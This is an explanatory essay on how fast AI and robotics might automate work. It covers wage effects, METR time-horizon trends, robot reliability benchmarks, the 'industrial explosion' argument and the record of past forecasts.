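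Whether a worker benefits from automation depends on how many other people can do the tasks that remain. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) argues that wages rise if automation removes the simpler parts of a job and fall if it removes the expert parts. For example, a restaurant manager whose agent handles the orders and the rota spends more time settling disputes, which fewer people do well. But if AI glasses showed a refrigeration fitter which valve to turn, people with much less training could do the job. Employers might then hire more fitters and pay each one less. Even a task that is a bottleneck can pay badly if many people can do it, such as waiting at the back door for a delivery.

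Any gain may also be temporary. In Restrepo's model, workers earn a premium while only they can do an essential task, and lose it suddenly if a technical advance lets machines take over the last such task. High wages could make that advance come sooner. Dizikes (2026), in *Study*, describes research co-authored by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu that found US firms since 1980 have often used automation to replace workers who earned more than similar workers elsewhere. If fitters' pay rises because robots can't install freezers, robot makers will have a stronger reason to develop robots for that job.

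## How fast could these limits fall?

How long people keep any extra pay for the remaining tasks depends on how soon machines learn to do them. The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

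The doubling time of AI time horizons seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doublings aren't all equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

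A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean a model can do three days of an employee's work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, so the times reflect how long a new hire or freelancer would take, and that most jobs involve other people and results that software can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the latest round, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 and 41 times too long.

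### Driving, robots and teamwork

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software with other fields. Horizons in mathematics, science questions and programming were doubling every two to six months, while the horizon in driving was doubling about every 20 months. The driving figure comes from Tesla owners' records of how far their cars went before a person had to take over. It may overstate how well Tesla's software drives, because owners may use it only where they expect it to work. The figure is also weak evidence about Waymo, which METR thought was probably far ahead.

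In the same comparison, agents' horizons for using ordinary programs were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, but were growing about as fast. Agents have since become much better at using these programs, so a field can start far behind and still catch up. METR also included 18 robot tasks but reports no growth rate for them in its text.

The closest thing to trend data on how well robots handle objects is an index from Playground, a company that offers to evaluate robot models. The index measures a model's odds of beating π0, Physical Intelligence's 2024 model. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the leading model's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. Two general-purpose models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, drove the more recent rise. Both are newer than any model in RoboColosseum, so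 RoboColosseum's results may already understate what general-purpose models can do.

The odds of beating an old model don't measure how often a robot finishes the job. On the five benchmarks that Playground has tracked longest, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in three months. That is also a clear acceleration, but much less dramatic than a ninefold rise. Three months is a short period for projecting a trend, and Playground says that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

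Longer jobs are much harder for robots. In the simulated tests of *LADDER* (2026), a robot model completed about 85% of tasks with a single subgoal. On a type of task that mostly had six or more subgoals, systems built on learned models succeeded 2.3% of the time on average. If each subgoal had an independent 85% chance of success, robots would finish more than a third of six-subgoal tasks. The two figures cover different systems and tasks, but the gap suggests that early errors make later steps harder. *LADDER* has been run only once, so it can't show how fast success rates are changing.

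No comparable series seems to exist for teamwork. Scores on τ²-bench rose to 99%, but its customers are simulated and cooperative, and each experiment with real people was run only once. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, depend on skills that its benchmarks mostly leave out. So nobody knows how quickly agents are getting better at dealing with people such as landlords.

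### From one failure in ten to one in 10,000

A picking robot that fails once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in ten needs help about once every ten shifts instead of 100 times a shift. The time it takes to improve that much is

time = log₂(current failure rate / target failure rate) × time per halving

The failure rate has to fall by a factor of 1,000, which is almost exactly ten halvings.

| Failure rate halves every | Time to get from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 |
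|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 years and 4 months |
| 12 months | 10 years |
| 20 months | nearly 17 years |

If a machine fails at random at a constant rate, doubling the time it can run without a failure halves its failure rate. METR treated driving roughly this way, so the last row shows what Tesla's old trend would imply. METR's doubling times for software can't be read the same way, because the models in its tests don't fail at random. On tasks near the limit of its ability, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A longer horizon therefore partly reflects an ability to do more kinds of task, rather than fewer mistakes on each one. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks.

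Success rates can also rise quickly while failure rates fall slowly. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's success rate rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, from 2.5% to 41.3%, but the failure rate fell by less than half, from 97.5% to 58.7%.

Robots start from a lower failure rate on tasks they have practised. With two arms and 100 demonstrations per task, π0.5 failed 6.4% of the time in RoboColosseum. That rate would have to halve six times to reach one failure in 1,000, which would take two years if it halved every four months and six years if it halved every year. Judging which pace is more likely would require a public record of how the failure rate on the same job has changed over several years, and no robot maker seems to have published one.

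### Reasons to expect fast progress

Robots now benefit from research outside robotics. If the best robot controllers are general-purpose models, every improvement AI companies make to perception or planning may also improve robots, and these companies spend far more than robot makers do.

AI also speeds up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't properly check these estimates because Anthropic had most of the key evidence redacted.

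*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the doubling is evidence against the view that a lack of computing power for experiments would cancel out the benefit of extra research labour. The doubling doesn't rule out such a bottleneck later. In robotics, physical trials are an additional bottleneck. Project Fetch showed how quickly agents can do the programming, but if trials take up half of a robotics project's time, the bottleneck formula implies that even an infinitely fast agent would only double the project's speed.

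Fleets of working robots may also supply much of the missing training data, as Goldberg expects. But the robots would need touch sensors to collect the data on touch that Brooks considers essential.

### Robots that build robots

Even perfect robots would change little until factories had made millions of them. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that production could eventually grow extremely fast. They work at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

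The argument starts with AI automating mental work, which is easier because it leaves more records and avoids the frictions of the physical world. AI could then direct human workers, watching through their phones and advising them from moment to moment. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Bringing ordinary workers close to the level of the best would double output, running firms as well as the best ones would triple it, and moving office workers to manual jobs could double it again. This estimate seems generous because good firms partly owe their lead to better equipment, which advice can't quickly improve, and because workers would have to accept constant monitoring.

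Output would then stop growing until robots could replace the workers. The argument assumes that robots will eventually do every physical task, including building more robots and the factories that make them. Davidson and Hadshar think this must be possible, since human bodies can already do all of these tasks. They don't say when it will happen, and everything that follows depends on it.

They then estimate how long such robots would take to double in number. US factories produce about half the value of their own buildings and equipment each year, so in theory they could copy themselves in two years, or about one if AI ran them better. A second estimate assumes that a humanoid costs $100,000 to make, is twice as productive as an average worker and works three shifts a day. It would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. After allowing for the cost of new factories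 and for cheaper labour, the doubling time is again about a year. However, an appendix puts the first doubling at "a few years", and the number of robots in the world last took six years to double.

Today's humanoids are far from these assumptions, because most are slower than people and can do only a few tasks.

In the last step, robots get cheaper as factories make more of them. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot population to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the population, and the first doubling takes a year, the population would grow 512-fold in a little over five years. If the first doubling took three years, the same growth would take nearly 16. Starting from 16,000 robots, roughly the number of humanoids installed in 2025, 512-fold growth would produce about 8 million, not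 many more than the 5 million industrial robots already in use. The doubling time might eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies and rats can multiply that fast.

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and Will MacAskill, argues that this kind of feedback is stronger in physical industry than in software. This is plausible if robots can do everything. But if people still had to do 5% of the work, the bottleneck formula would limit the speedup to a factor of 20. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge the related problem that some machine or piece of infrastructure might get cheaper much more slowly than robots and hold back the rest.

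### Reasons to expect delay

Physical trials take time. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. A picking robot could make those attempts in 30 shifts of 1,000 picks. A robot that installs one freezer an hour would need 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of 40-hour weeks. A hundred robots could finish in two months, but somebody would have to find 30,000 freezers to install, and perhaps repeat much of the test after a major software change. Rare dangers can take even longer to find, as Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones showed.

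A new factory usually takes one or two years to build, and its suppliers may have to expand first. AI could shorten the planning, but builders would still have to wait for concrete to set and machines to arrive.

Organisations also adapt slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that human and organisational change will set the pace. Their main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing in simulation, rather than concluding, as some people do, that AI can't change much. They also criticise resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor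 argued that in safety-critical fields, use of AI lags decades behind invention.

They may underestimate how far new companies can avoid the problem. Waymo didn't have to persuade taxi firms to reorganise, and Amazon can design a warehouse around its robots. A company installing kitchen robots would probably find the problem harder to avoid, because it would need the cooperation of restaurants, landlords and insurers for every kitchen.

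Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that rapid progress on easily checked tasks will carry over to open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Playground's results are some evidence against this, because progress in robot control seems to have sped up too, though many robot tasks are also easy to check.

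### Forecasts and their record

Earlier forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. More than seven years later, Waymo, the market leader, had fewer than 5,000 driverless cars. In July 2024, Musk expected Tesla to be using its Optimus humanoids in its own factories in 2025 and hoped it would be making large numbers for other companies in 2026. In 2026, Tesla was still clearing factory space to build them.

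In January 2018, Brooks, who is much more sceptical, published a list of predictions with dates. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would take passengers between points of their choice before 2032. Waymo was doing so in San Francisco by 2024, although with remote staff to help. Musk was most wrong about how fast a company could build and deploy a fleet, while Brooks was most wrong about when the technology would work at all. In a prediction that is still open, Brooks said dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030, and he hoped they would by 2040.

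The boldest recent forecasts are about AI research. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will likely surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, the most optimistic of them had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The update relies heavily on METR's estimate for Anthropic, and it doesn't forecast when robots will match manual workers. If it is right, work on robotics software could speed up a great deal within two years, but trials and factories would take longer.

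In July 2025, METR suggested that even in fields where AI could then replace people only for seconds or minutes, horizons might grow to days or weeks within five years. Playground's forecast is more specific and can be tested sooner. If the pace since September 2026 continues, within a year the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark, for about $12 each. It would still fail one task in ten, and that failure rate would have to halve about ten times to reach one in 10,000.
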